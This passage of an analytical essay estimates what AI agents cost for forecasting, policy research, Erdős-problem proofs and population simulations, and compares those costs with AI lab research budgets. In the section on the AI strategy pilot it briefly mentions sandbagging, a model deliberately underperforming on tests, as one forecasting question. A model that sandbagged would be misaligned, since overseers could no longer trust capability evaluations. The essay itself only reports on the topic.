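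The surveys don't show how many runs of a strong bot are worth combining. In autumn 2025, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts, and Metaculus recommends combining three to seven varied runs using models from different developers. In spring 2026, bots that combined forecasts scored slightly lower than those that didn't, but the correlation of −0.19 could be due to chance. Bot makers might also combine forecasts because their individual ones are unreliable, which would make combining seem unhelpful even if it improves accuracy.

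A direct test would be to enter three versions of the same strong bot, with one, five and fifty runs per question. At $1.40 a run, the fifty-run version would cost about $21,000 for a season of 297 questions, or less if the runs shared their research. A fourth version could use the same budget for fifty agents that each investigate a different part of the question.

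## Case reports on hard policy questions and long research tasks

In the first half of 2026, FutureSearch ran a small pilot in which separate agents worked on different parts of each question. The questions were much harder than those in forecasting tournaments, and most won't have an answer for years.

### A pilot on AI strategy

The pilot's author wrote twelve broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI will lead to an extreme concentration of power and wealth. Software turned these into narrower questions, then into forecasting questions that events could settle. For example, a question about international cooperation led to one about whether, by the end of 2027, the US and China would set up a joint group to verify AI safety commitments.

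The author picked three forecasting questions for each broad question, 36 in all, and had an agent running on Claude Opus list ten research subquestions for each forecasting question. One forecasting question was whether a US federal court would strike down a state AI safety law by June 2028 because federal law overrides it. Its subquestions included which existing federal laws could override state laws, how likely Congress was to pass a new one that would, and which parts of the state laws were most vulnerable.

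Agents researched the subquestions for only five of the 36 questions. For each of these five, an agent researched each of the ten subquestions, another agent looked for missing information, and a simple prompt turned the findings into a forecast. If one agent wrote each list of subquestions and one filled the gaps for each forecast, the total is 36 + 50 + 5 = 91 agent runs, not counting the software that generated the forecasting questions. The 50 research runs covered 14% of the 360 subquestions.

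The author scored each step out of 10, where 10 means ready to use and 5 means it would need a lot of custom engineering to work well enough.

| Step | Score | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding important questions | 9 | Confused AI that can work out what is ethically best with AI that has safe goals |
| Turning them into forecasting questions | 6.5 | Asked about outdated models and chose dates that were too early |
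| Writing research subquestions | 7.5 | Overlooked outside causes |
| Doing the research | 7 | Collected evidence where the question called for reasoning |
| Making the forecast | 6.5 | Relied too much on the lack of past cases |

These are one person's impressions, and the author was hoping to raise grants for a larger system. The accuracy of the forecasts is also unknown.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement, which more compute may not fix. One question was about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The agent put a lot of weight on a review of about 3,000 records that had found no natural cases, and too little on how more capable models might behave.

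The author published no cost for the pilot, but FutureSearch's prices allow a rough estimate. The company lists 1 to 11 cents for one AI agent to research one item, and $0.30 to $2 for a team of agents to work on one question. At these prices, 91 single-agent runs would cost $1 to $10, and team runs on all 50 subquestions would cost $15 to $100. The Opus agents may have cost more, because FutureSearch tunes its products to keep costs low. Even so, the few days the author spent building the pilot were probably worth more than the compute.

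### How agent runs multiply

The pilot had one layer of research subquestions. If every question were split into ten subquestions, a second layer would need 100 research runs and a third would need 1,000. With b subquestions per question and d layers, the lowest layer takes b^d runs. Agents also have to combine the answers. If one agent combines each set of ten, three layers need another 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 runs.

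| Layers | Research runs | Combining runs | Cost at $2 a run | Cost for all 36 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | $22 | about $800 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | $222 | about $8,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 111 | $2,222 | about $80,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,111 | $22,222 | about $800,000 |

An organisation that cares about AI strategy could easily afford to run three layers once. Repeating the whole investigation weekly would cost about $4.2 million a year, and repeating it daily would cost $29 million.

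Splitting each question into five subquestions instead of ten also cuts the research runs needed for three layers from 1,000 to 125. Storing earlier findings could save about as much if agents had already researched half the questions in every layer. A person or a model could also drop unpromising branches, as the pilot's author did by choosing five questions out of 36. But the pilot didn't compare its forecasts with simpler ones, so it gives no evidence that even the first layer improved accuracy.

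A deep tree may also lose much of what its agents find. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared what seven models retrieved with the reports they wrote from it. The reports omitted or only partly covered 47% of the relevant points that the retrieved material covered fully. If every round of summarising lost the same share, about 15% of the points would be left after three rounds. Some of this loss is harmless, because a good summary leaves out unimportant details, but dropping an important finding wastes the compute used to find it.

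### What a research report costs

Several tests of research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find, report costs. Huang and colleagues asked agents for reports on 144 topics, many of them historical, such as the temperance movement. They scored each report on how much of a hidden set of related facts from Wikipedia it covered. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) gives costs for shorter reports on 119 topics, and *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) gives them for answering questions from an archive of scanned financial records.

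| Test | Agent or model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | o3 Deep Research | $2.13 |
| Huang and colleagues | Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | $0.56 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen Deep Research | $0.21 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about $0.01 |
| *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* | sol-research-first | $2.82 |
| *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* | owa-glm5 | $0.52 |
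| *TreasuryQA Bench* | Gemini 4 Argon | $2.45 |
| *TreasuryQA Bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.56 |
| *TreasuryQA Bench* | GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.62 |

A research report therefore costs about as much as a researched forecast, and a few dollars is enough for any of these agents. Each of Opus 5.5's attempts in the archive test would have cost about $10 without the discount for rereading text.

In Huang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Flash's one-cent reports covered 43% of the facts, compared with 49% for o3 Deep Research and 35% for Qwen Deep Research. The comparison favors DeepSeek V4 Flash because it searched a copy of Wikipedia, where the facts came from. Qwen3.8 Max covered 48% with that copy but only 37% with its own web search. Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 57%.

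On 24 of the topics, Huang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, in a more thorough open-source research program. The program averaged 693 model calls per report instead of 28, and coverage rose from 45% to 57%, close to the 59% that Opus 5, the best model, reached on the same topics.

Not all of this gain came from better research. The thorough program searched the web instead of Wikipedia, and its reports averaged about 7,100 words instead of 1,400, which gave them more room for facts. In a separate test, asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to cut its reports from about 1,450 words to 1,200 lowered coverage from 43% to 38%. A busy official might still prefer a shorter report with lower coverage.

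A model can also use more tokens and cover fewer facts. For a report on Horn & Hardart, a chain of vending-machine restaurants, GLM 5.2 used twice as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Flash but covered 29% of the facts, while DeepSeek covered 46%. GLM spent part of its effort going back to the same sources.

Published costs for commercial research agents are often guesses. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) estimated one agent's cost by scaling another agent's known cost by how long each ran. *Idea2Prior* (2026) points out that subscription prices don't show what a single query costs. *MedProbeBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing medical guidelines, reports that the best ordinary models with search cost $0.03 to $0.10 per task and scored about 0.53. The best research agents scored 0.58 to 0.63, at a cost it calls "substantially higher".

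### Tests on policy work

Costs are much harder to find for policy analysis itself, and the research reports above are an imperfect substitute because a report can cover every relevant fact and still give bad advice. According to *POLIS-Bench* (2025), policy analysis also involves weighing trade-offs, understanding competing political views and assessing social effects.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) is one of the few tests of whether splitting a policy question among agents helps. It uses legislative records, lobbying disclosures and company filings to link policies to the people and organisations they affect. Either a single model reasoned about all the affected parties together, or each party had its own agent, which worked alone or in contact with the others. A fine-tuned model predicted the effects on each party best. Dividing the work among agents helped to explain how the effects came about,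 which a policymaker may also need. But a group of agents uses extra compute on every question, while fine-tuning uses most of its extra compute once.

Two tests cover intelligence work. *Before the Action* (2026) gave 15 models 988 cases and asked for hypotheses about what might happen. The models either answered directly or could first use techniques from intelligence analysis, such as comparing each piece of evidence with several competing explanations. The paper describes the effect of these techniques as "conditional", which suggests that the extra inference doesn't always improve the results. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on the steps that analysts of computer attacks follow, from sorting incoming material to drafting a report. They also built a system that lets human experts correct the AI's work as it proceeds.

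More attempts may not help where a model lacks knowledge. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on real Romanian bills and found that invented claims were a greater risk than consistent political bias. How often a model made things up depended on the task and on how well its training data covered the subject. In Project APE, agents write studies of economic policies that compete against published human papers. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, asks whether these agents do better when they follow approaches already common in the literature. If they do, governments may find it hardest to get good AI analysis on new and unusual questions, where they most need help.

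Human work can also be a large part of the cost. A small team wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) with AI between October and December 2025. People set the direction, checked the facts and repeatedly found the same kinds of errors in the AI's drafts. The team believed AI made the work faster and more thorough. A token bill for such a report would still leave out most of the labour.

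### An expensive task without experiments

Mathematical research can take a lot of compute for inference alone. Proving a theorem requires thinking, reading and sometimes calculation, but not training new models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step.

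In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), five models each made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom expect a solution to cost roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate.

They also report a billing mistake. Their software charged Astra's tokens at a cheaper model's prices, so Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. At the true prices, the whole run must have cost about $37,000. The roughly $20,000 they report seems to count each attempt only up to the intended limit. Astra also solved a third problem, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405.

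Epoch then let Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total, but nobody could have known beforehand which problems would be cheap. The rest of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 on 56 problems that Astra never solved.

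The cost a company announces for a discovery may cover only the successful attempts. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The cheapest solutions to Epoch's five problems, counting one per problem, cost about $1,600 in total, so the two figures are roughly consistent if OpenAI counted only the work that succeeded. OpenAI's wording suggests that it did, but isn't conclusive. Similarly, an account of one useful policy investigation may leave out all the ones that led nowhere.

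Epoch also paid to make the proofs checkable by computer. When OpenAI's AI solved an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A mathematician who accepted ordinary written proofs might therefore pay much less for some answers, but would have to check them by hand.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The earlier failed attempts therefore didn't mean that the remaining problems were out of reach. Someone with a fixed budget might do better to wait for a stronger model than to keep running the current one.

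### When extra attempts can be checked

A proof checker makes it worthwhile to pay for many failures. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, six independent attempts will produce at least one solution 91% of the time, and the software will recognise it. Policy advice has no such checker, so someone has to decide which answer to trust. Let p be the share of attempts that are right. Let t be the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake. Then

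share of accepted answers that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Lean accepts practically no wrong answers (f is close to zero), so almost every accepted answer is right even if the chance of an attempt being right (p) is tiny. About 14 of Epoch's roughly 200 attempts succeeded, which makes p about 0.07. If a fallible judge assessed attempts with that success rate and accepted 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, only about 40% of the accepted answers would be right. Making ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many accepted answers without raising that share. To raise it, the buyer would need a better judge or a better model.

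AI judges can disagree a lot about policy work. *Learning from AVA* (2026) compared AVA, an assistant for policy research, with a Perplexity product, using 300 World Bank documents. With Grok 3 as the judge, AVA led by 8.35 to 7.77. With a Qwen model as the judge, the two were almost tied, at 8.81 and 8.77. If a buyer used one of these judges to pick the best of a hundred policy reports, the result could depend heavily on which judge they used.

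Human judges are expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast their method with First Proof, a project in which thirty experts reviewed 39 written proofs. Each proof had two or three reviewers, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews. If each review took five hours at $100 an hour, both guesses, the checking cost $39,000 to $58,500. Experts also usually agree more readily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a policy is wise.

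Parts of a policy report can still be checked. If a report recommends requiring companies to have a licence to train large AI models, an agent can look up what a bill says and how many companies it would affect, but no source can confirm that the added safety is worth the delay. Even the factual checks can take more compute than writing the report. The fact-checking agent in *DeepFact* (2026) may run up to ten searches per claim. If it checked 50 claims one at a time, it could use 500 searches, while the most expensive agent in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* used about 31 to write a whole report.

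AI may also need human help with the checking. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, studied teams that checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. People with AI help did better than AI-led teams, but no better than human-only teams. Newer models may do better, but the study is a reason not to assume that AI can check its own policy research with little compute.

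A tree of subquestions partly avoids the problem of choosing among attempts, because each run supplies a different part of the answer. But if a conclusion depends on ten answers and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. A conclusion that rests on several separate lines of evidence is much safer, because it can still be right if a few of them are wrong.

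Reading the results can cost more than producing them. At $2 a run, 1,000 research runs cost $2,000. If each run produced a report of about 940 words, the average for the most expensive agent in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, an expert reading 250 words a minute would need about 63 hours to read them all. At $100 an hour, that would cost about three times as much as the runs.

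## Simulations that use thousands or millions of agents

Agents can also help study a policy by simulating the people it would affect. To find out whether a tax credit would bring people back to work, an analyst can simulate workers and employers, introduce the credit and count how many agents take jobs. This is the strongest argument for large agent populations, because a policy's effects may depend on how millions of people react to it and to one another. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's AI strategy. It cites earlier simulations of vaccine hesitancy, diplomatic positions and a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

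### From profiles to a result

The analyst first gives every agent a profile, such as a 45-year-old driver with two children and a low income, usually from census or survey data. In each round, software combines this profile with the agent's memories and what the agent can see, such as a friend's message or the unemployment rate. The model reads this text and chooses an action. The software carries out the agents' actions, updates wages and prices, adds the events to the agents' memories and starts the next round. At the end, the software adds up the results, and the analyst compares them with those from a run without the tax credit.

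An early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), had 25 agents living in a simulated town called Smallville. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed each agent to see whether news of a Valentine's Day party had spread and which agents knew one another. The share of pairs who knew each other had risen from 17% to 74%. The interviews tested whether the agents could form a community, but not whether a real town would behave the same way.

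### What a run costs

If every agent makes one decision per round, a run costs

agents × rounds × tokens per step × price per token

With 10,000 agents, 100 rounds and 2,000 tokens a step, the model processes 2 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $2,000.

One run is rarely enough, because chance affects the agents' choices and the analyst wants to compare policies. Testing ten versions of a policy 20 times each takes 200 runs. Compute per step also rises as the agents' memories grow. If each of 100 rounds adds 200 tokens and the agent rereads them all, its memory averages 9,900 tokens, which raises the average step from 2,000 tokens to 11,900. A stronger model might use ten times as much compute per token.

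| Version | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic run | 2 billion | $2,000 |
| 200 runs | 400 billion | $400,000 |
| One run with growing memory | 11.9 billion | $11,900 |
| One run with a stronger model | 2 billion | $20,000 |
| All three changes | 2.4 trillion | $23.8 million |

The last figure is about two thirds of the yearly cost of the 2,000 GPUs in the earlier example of an AI researcher, although a discount for rereading would lower it. The population is still 10,000, and most of the increase comes from repeated runs. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that researchers need these runs to learn how far a result depends on chance and on their own settings. Older simulations, whose agents follow simple rules, can often run thousands of times on ordinary processors, but the cost of language models can make that many runs impractical.

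Existing simulations keep costs down by using small models and short prompts. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the compute for AgentSociety, a simulated city where agents travel, work, shop and send messages. With 30,000 agents on 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs, a round took 252 seconds at best and covered 300 seconds of simulated time. Each agent called a small open-weight model about once a round, using about 410 tokens. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to about 27 cents per million tokens, $970 per simulated day and $350,000 per simulated year.

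Another way to save compute is to leave most agents inactive. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) simulates X and Reddit. A recommender system picks posts for each agent, which can respond with actions such as liking, reposting or following. In the largest experiment, a million ordinary agents each had a 1% chance of being active at each of 60 steps, which gives about 600,000 activations instead of 60 million. The experiment took up to a week on 24 A100 GPUs, or at most about $8,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. But a step in *OASIS* normally represents three minutes, so 60 steps cover only three hours of simulated time.

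### Sharing one answer among many agents

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between compute, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves. AgentTorch sacrifices some individual detail to simulate more agents. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues used it in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) to simulate all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used about 400 model queries to generate one decision for every resident.

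AgentTorch groups residents who would receive the same prompt into archetypes. The prompt gives a person's gender, age, area and income, along with local infections, the length of the pandemic and any government payment. The researchers asked the model several times for each archetype whether the person would go to work. If the model answers yes two times out of three, each resident of that archetype works with a probability of two thirds. The software draws each resident's decision separately, so people of the same archetype can act differently without separate model calls.

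The number of queries is archetypes × decisions × repeats, and doesn't depend on the size of the population. At an assumed 500 tokens per query and $1 per million tokens, 400 queries cost 20 cents, while a separate query for each resident would cost $4,200. The saving depends on many agents sharing the same prompt, and agents that remember their own conversations and experiences would soon need separate prompts.

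Researchers can also train a small model to imitate the language model. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) collected a language model's reactions to other people's opinions and trained a small neural network to predict them. They then used the network in place of most language model calls in a simulation of how opinions spread among a billion agents. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar paths whether the network replaced none, half or all of the calls. The network matched the language model less closely on individual topics. For a statement about AI causing mass unemployment, the share of conversations that changed someone's opinion differed by 8.6 percentage points between the two.

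A simple formula needs even less compute. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) paid 67 cents for 6,000 decisions by a language model acting as households, then fitted a twelve-parameter formula that runs on a laptop. He found that the method's success depends mainly on what the agents can see. If they all react to the same public figure, such as the inflation rate, their individual differences average out, and the formula's error shrinks with the square root of the population. If each community sees different news, some error remains no matter how many agents there are, unless the formula treats the communities separately.

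These substitutes work best when the analyst has many similar questions. *APS* (2026) notes that a trained substitute generally needs new model answers and more training before it can handle a new population, topic or language model. A policy that puts people in an unfamiliar situation may therefore require some of the compute that the substitute would otherwise save. Even so, simulating a population of millions doesn't by itself require a lot of compute.

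### Whether more agents improve predictions

Chopra and colleagues provide the best evidence that scale helps. They allowed 300 language model queries per step and compared three ways of forecasting infections and unemployment in New York. The first used archetypes for the whole city, the second gave 300 agents one query each and scaled up the results, and the third simulated the whole city with fixed rules and no language model.

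| Method | Agents | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 25 | 95 |
| Fixed rules | 8.4 million | 41 | 2,915 |
| One query per agent | 300 | 57 | 4,312 |

These are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The fixed rules beat the 300 model-driven agents, which suggests that for this problem, simulating the full population mattered more than making each agent sophisticated. An epidemic among 300 people can die out by chance, so 300 was probably too few. But the test doesn't show that the forecast needed 8.4 million agents, because Chopra and colleagues didn't try archetypes with, say, 10,000 or 100,000. The test also covers only one city in a famous pandemic, and they acknowledge that a model's training data may have included later events.

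The OASIS experiments are weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues compared their simulator with 198 real posts that had each spread among 100 to 700 users. The simulated posts reached roughly the right number of people, with an error of about 30%, but the chains of reposts were too short. To test the effect of scale, they increased the population from 196 to about 100,000. The opinions of the original 196 agents became more varied and, according to an AI judge, more helpful. Neither change shows that the simulation became more realistic, and nobody checked the million-agent run against a real event of that size.

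As with averaging repeated forecasts, the benefit of more agents often runs out early. Suppose a simulation estimates the share of people who support a policy, and the true figure is near 50%. If N agents answer independently and the model has a bias b, the typical error is

√(b² + 0.25/N)

With a bias of 5 percentage points, the error is 7.1 points for 100 agents, 5.2 for 1,000 and 5.0 for either 10,000 or a billion. Larger populations are more useful for studying small groups, since a group that makes up 1% of the public has only 100 members in a population of 10,000. Larger populations can also matter when agents infect or persuade one another, because the formula for these errors assumes that agents don't influence one another.

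Guan and colleagues' results were precise but biased. In five runs with a billion agents, the share holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01%. But when agents discussed whether short videos harm attention, switching from French to Chinese increased the share of conversations that changed someone's opinion, from 25% to 30%. In a separate test with 1,000 agents, opinions stayed balanced when agents had few connections and became sceptical when they had many. The billion agents shared 10,000 profiles, so each profile had about 100,000 copies. Adding more copies can't correct the language model or supply views missing from the profiles.

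A larger population can even introduce an error. Itkin estimated that groups of GPT-4o agents stop reaching agreement when they have more than about 900 members. This limit came from the model's trouble judging which opinion was more common in a long list, rather than from a property of large societies. It disappeared when Itkin put the total for each opinion in the prompt.

Matching known facts isn't always good evidence either. EconAgent, a simulated economy, reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. Itkin replaced the agents' decisions about work with coin flips and got a stronger correlation (−0.998, compared with the published −0.918). The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working, so any behaviour would reproduce the law. EconAgent also produced a Phillips curve, in which inflation falls as unemployment rises.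 The curve did depend on the agents' behaviour, but in Itkin's version the correlation changed from −0.43 to −0.73 when the prompt asked the model to reason first.

### Simulated people who are too much alike

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared simulated people with the individuals they represented. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then imitates each person and predicts answers it hasn't seen.

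Simulations given only people's demographics correctly predicted 60.4% of their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. Adding interviews and other survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%. The participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

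Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which makes weak simulations look good. *Conditional Endorsement* cites a figure of 85% from the original version of Park and colleagues' study. The figure in the current version is 92%, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. On a scale where that simple guess scores 0% and people's own consistency scores 100%, the best of these simulations scores about 67% and the demographic one only 5%.

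Earlier critics had found that simulated groups also get overall patterns wrong, and these errors matter more for policy than errors about individuals. Park and colleagues measured eight of these distortions, including the following four.

| Measure | Demographics only | With interviews and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
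| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Simulated people disagree with each other less than real people do, and their views on one subject predict their views on others too well. An official who relied on them might underestimate opposition to a policy or miss people with unusual combinations of views. The official might also expect far too much from a public campaign, because even the better simulations exaggerated the effects measured in experiments about fivefold.

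Interviews and surveys closed about half of the gap on most of these measures. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on other participants' answers closed a median of 69% of the gap across all eight measures and raised accuracy to 75.2%. But this method requires asking real people the same questions that the simulation is supposed to answer. Simulations might still rank options correctly even when they exaggerate the differences between them. Across the five experiments, the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. Five experiments are too few to rely on, but a rough ranking might be enough for an early choice among a hundred messages.

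The better simulations need more data rather than many more agents. An average interview is about 6,500 words, or roughly 8,700 tokens. If the model reread the whole interview for each of 150 questions, simulating all the participants would take about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $7,000 at an assumed $5 per million tokens. Paying the participants $60 each cost about $63,000. The interviews could also be shorter. When a random 80% of each transcript was removed, simulations based on interviews alone kept about three quarters of their advantage over those based on demographics.

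Guan and colleagues recommend treating simulated results as hypotheses to test on real people. For example, a government could simulate hundreds of versions of a policy and then test the best few in a small survey or trial.

### Wargames and negotiations

In a wargame, a few agents play governments, companies or military commanders, each with its own aims and secret information. The agents exchange messages and choose moves, and a referee, which can be ordinary software or another model, works out the consequences. Although there are few agents, each may need a strong model and a long history of the game. Suppose eight agents play 50 turns and each processes 100,000 tokens a turn. One game uses 40 million tokens, which costs $400 at $10 per million.

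Most of the cost again comes from repetition. By a standard calculation, an analyst would need about 3,800 games with a policy and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the risk of war from 10% to 12%. Those games would cost about $3 million. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points would take only about 60 games with the policy and 60 without it, at a total cost of roughly $50,000.

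Negotiations and markets also depend on the kind of behaviour that Park and colleagues found hardest to simulate, which was how people play economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma for real money. The agents' choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most. Even with a person's interview and survey answers, the agents predicted that person's choices no better than guessing the average would. Average behaviour can still look human, as when Guan and colleagues' agents offered a partner 41% of the money in a bargaining game, within the usual human range of 40% to 50%. But a wargame with eight players depends on what particular leaders do, so realistic averages across thousands of people help little.

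Running more games can't correct a model's mistakes about how a government would behave. Analysts could look for such mistakes by replaying past crises, though there are few crises to replay and the models' training data probably includes how they ended.

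## A worked comparison of analysis and AI research budgets

A forecast costs a few dollars and a large simulation can cost millions, so a comparison with AI research must start with how much analysis an organisation wants in a year. The three examples below range from a modest forecasting service to an institution with thousands of analysts, with all costs based on API prices.

The forecasting service renews each of its 10,000 forecasts every week at $5 per forecast, near the top of the range in Ye and colleagues' experiment. A research programme takes on 1,000 hard questions a year and uses 1,000 agent runs on each. Each run costs $10, more than three times the cost of the most expensive research report in the earlier tests. The institution has 5,000 analysts, each using as much agent time as an OpenAI researcher did in mid-August 2026. That agent time cost more than $600 a day for the median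 researcher and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile.

| Example | Calculation | Cost per year | Share of $9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly forecasts | 10,000 × 52 × $5 | $2.6 million | 0.03% |
| Hard questions | 1,000 × 1,000 × $10 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Analyst posts, median use | 5,000 × 365 × $600 | $1.1 billion | 12% |
| Analyst posts, heavy use | 5,000 × 365 × $7,000 | $12.8 billion | 142% |

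The last column compares each cost with OpenAI's projected research compute for 2025, a figure that Epoch AI calls quite uncertain. The first two examples are a negligible share of it. The analyst posts would be a noticeable share at median use and would cost more than the whole research budget at heavy use.

The research programme's thousand runs per question, at $10 each, amount to roughly a month of work by one agent. If a tenth of OpenAI's researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600, the average researcher used at least $940 a day. The researchers ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so an eight-hour agent-workday cost at least $300. At that rate, $10 buys no more than about 16 minutes of agent time, and a thousand runs add up to about 33 agent-workdays.

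By the same average, a staff with OpenAI's mix of light and heavy users would cost at least $1.7 billion, so $1.1 billion is too low for them. But OpenAI doesn't say whether its daily figures include weekends. If analysts used agents on only 250 days a year, every figure for the posts would fall by almost a third.

The posts would also need people. OpenAI found that humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Assuming one person per post at $200,000 a year, salaries would add $1 billion a year, about as much as inference at median use.

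### Putting both sides in the same year

The shares for analyst posts are too high because they compare agent use in 2026 with a research budget from 2025. OpenAI also spent more in 2025 than the projection may suggest. TechSpot reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The figures come from audited accounts that journalist Ed Zitron shared with the Financial Times, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

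The larger number overstates research compute because it includes salaries. The payments to Microsoft may understate it because OpenAI also used other suppliers. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would put research compute at $25 billion if we assume that half goes to research.

| Example | $10.6 billion (paid to Microsoft, 2025) | $19.2 billion (all R&D, 2025) | $25 billion (assumed for 2026) |
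|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly forecasts | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Hard questions | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Analyst posts, $600 a day | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Analyst posts, $7,000 a day | 121% | 67% | 51% |

The 2026 column is the fairest comparison, but agent use has kept rising since August. The blogger Simon Willison published OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily spending, which was near zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. By October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. At June's median, the 5,000 posts would have cost about $270 million a year. At October's rates, they would cost $4.4 billion at the median and $42 billion at the 90th percentile, or 18% and 168% of the $25 billion.

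The estimate at median use thus rose 16-fold in four months, although nothing about analysis had changed. It is based on spending by people who mostly write code and run experiments. Analysts might need less, because their agents would soon run out of new sources on many questions. The slower growth of agent use among OpenAI's lawyers also suggests this.

Many organisations could afford the other two examples. The hard-question programme costs $10 million, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that about 250 customers already spend at least that much with Anthropic each year and nearly 12,000 spend at least $100,000.

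### One analyst and one AI researcher

In August, the annualized cost of inference per OpenAI researcher was about $0.22 million at the median and $2.6 million at the 90th percentile. Experiments for the earlier hypothetical AI researcher with 2,000 GPUs cost $35 million a year.

| Inference per researcher | Cost per year | Experiment spending per $1 of inference |
|---|---|---|
| August median | $0.22 million | $160 |
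| August, 90th percentile | $2.6 million | $14 |
| October median | $0.88 million | $40 |
| October, 90th percentile | $8.4 million | $4 |

If an analyst needs as much inference as the August median and no experiments, the compute for one AI researcher at that median would support about 160 analysts. Compute for all 5,000 analysts would cost as much as the experiments of 31 AI researchers if each analyst used $600 a day, or 365 if each used $7,000.

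But a typical OpenAI researcher probably uses fewer than 2,000 GPUs. At $35 million per researcher, $25 billion would pay for the experiments of only about 710 people, with nothing left for final training runs. My guess is that the research organisation has 1,000 members and that half of the $25 billion goes to experiments, which gives each member $12.5 million for experiments. That is still 14 times the October median for inference, but only about one and a half times what the heaviest tenth of users spend on inference. Those heavy users may also run more experiments than their colleagues, which would make their ratio of experiment spending to inference spending higher.

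The rise in inference doesn't seem to have replaced experiments. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter were higher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, although it also had much more compute by then. If agents make experiments easier to start, they could increase demand for experiment compute, and the gap in compute use between researchers and analysts might persist.

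### Whether the same analysis is getting cheaper

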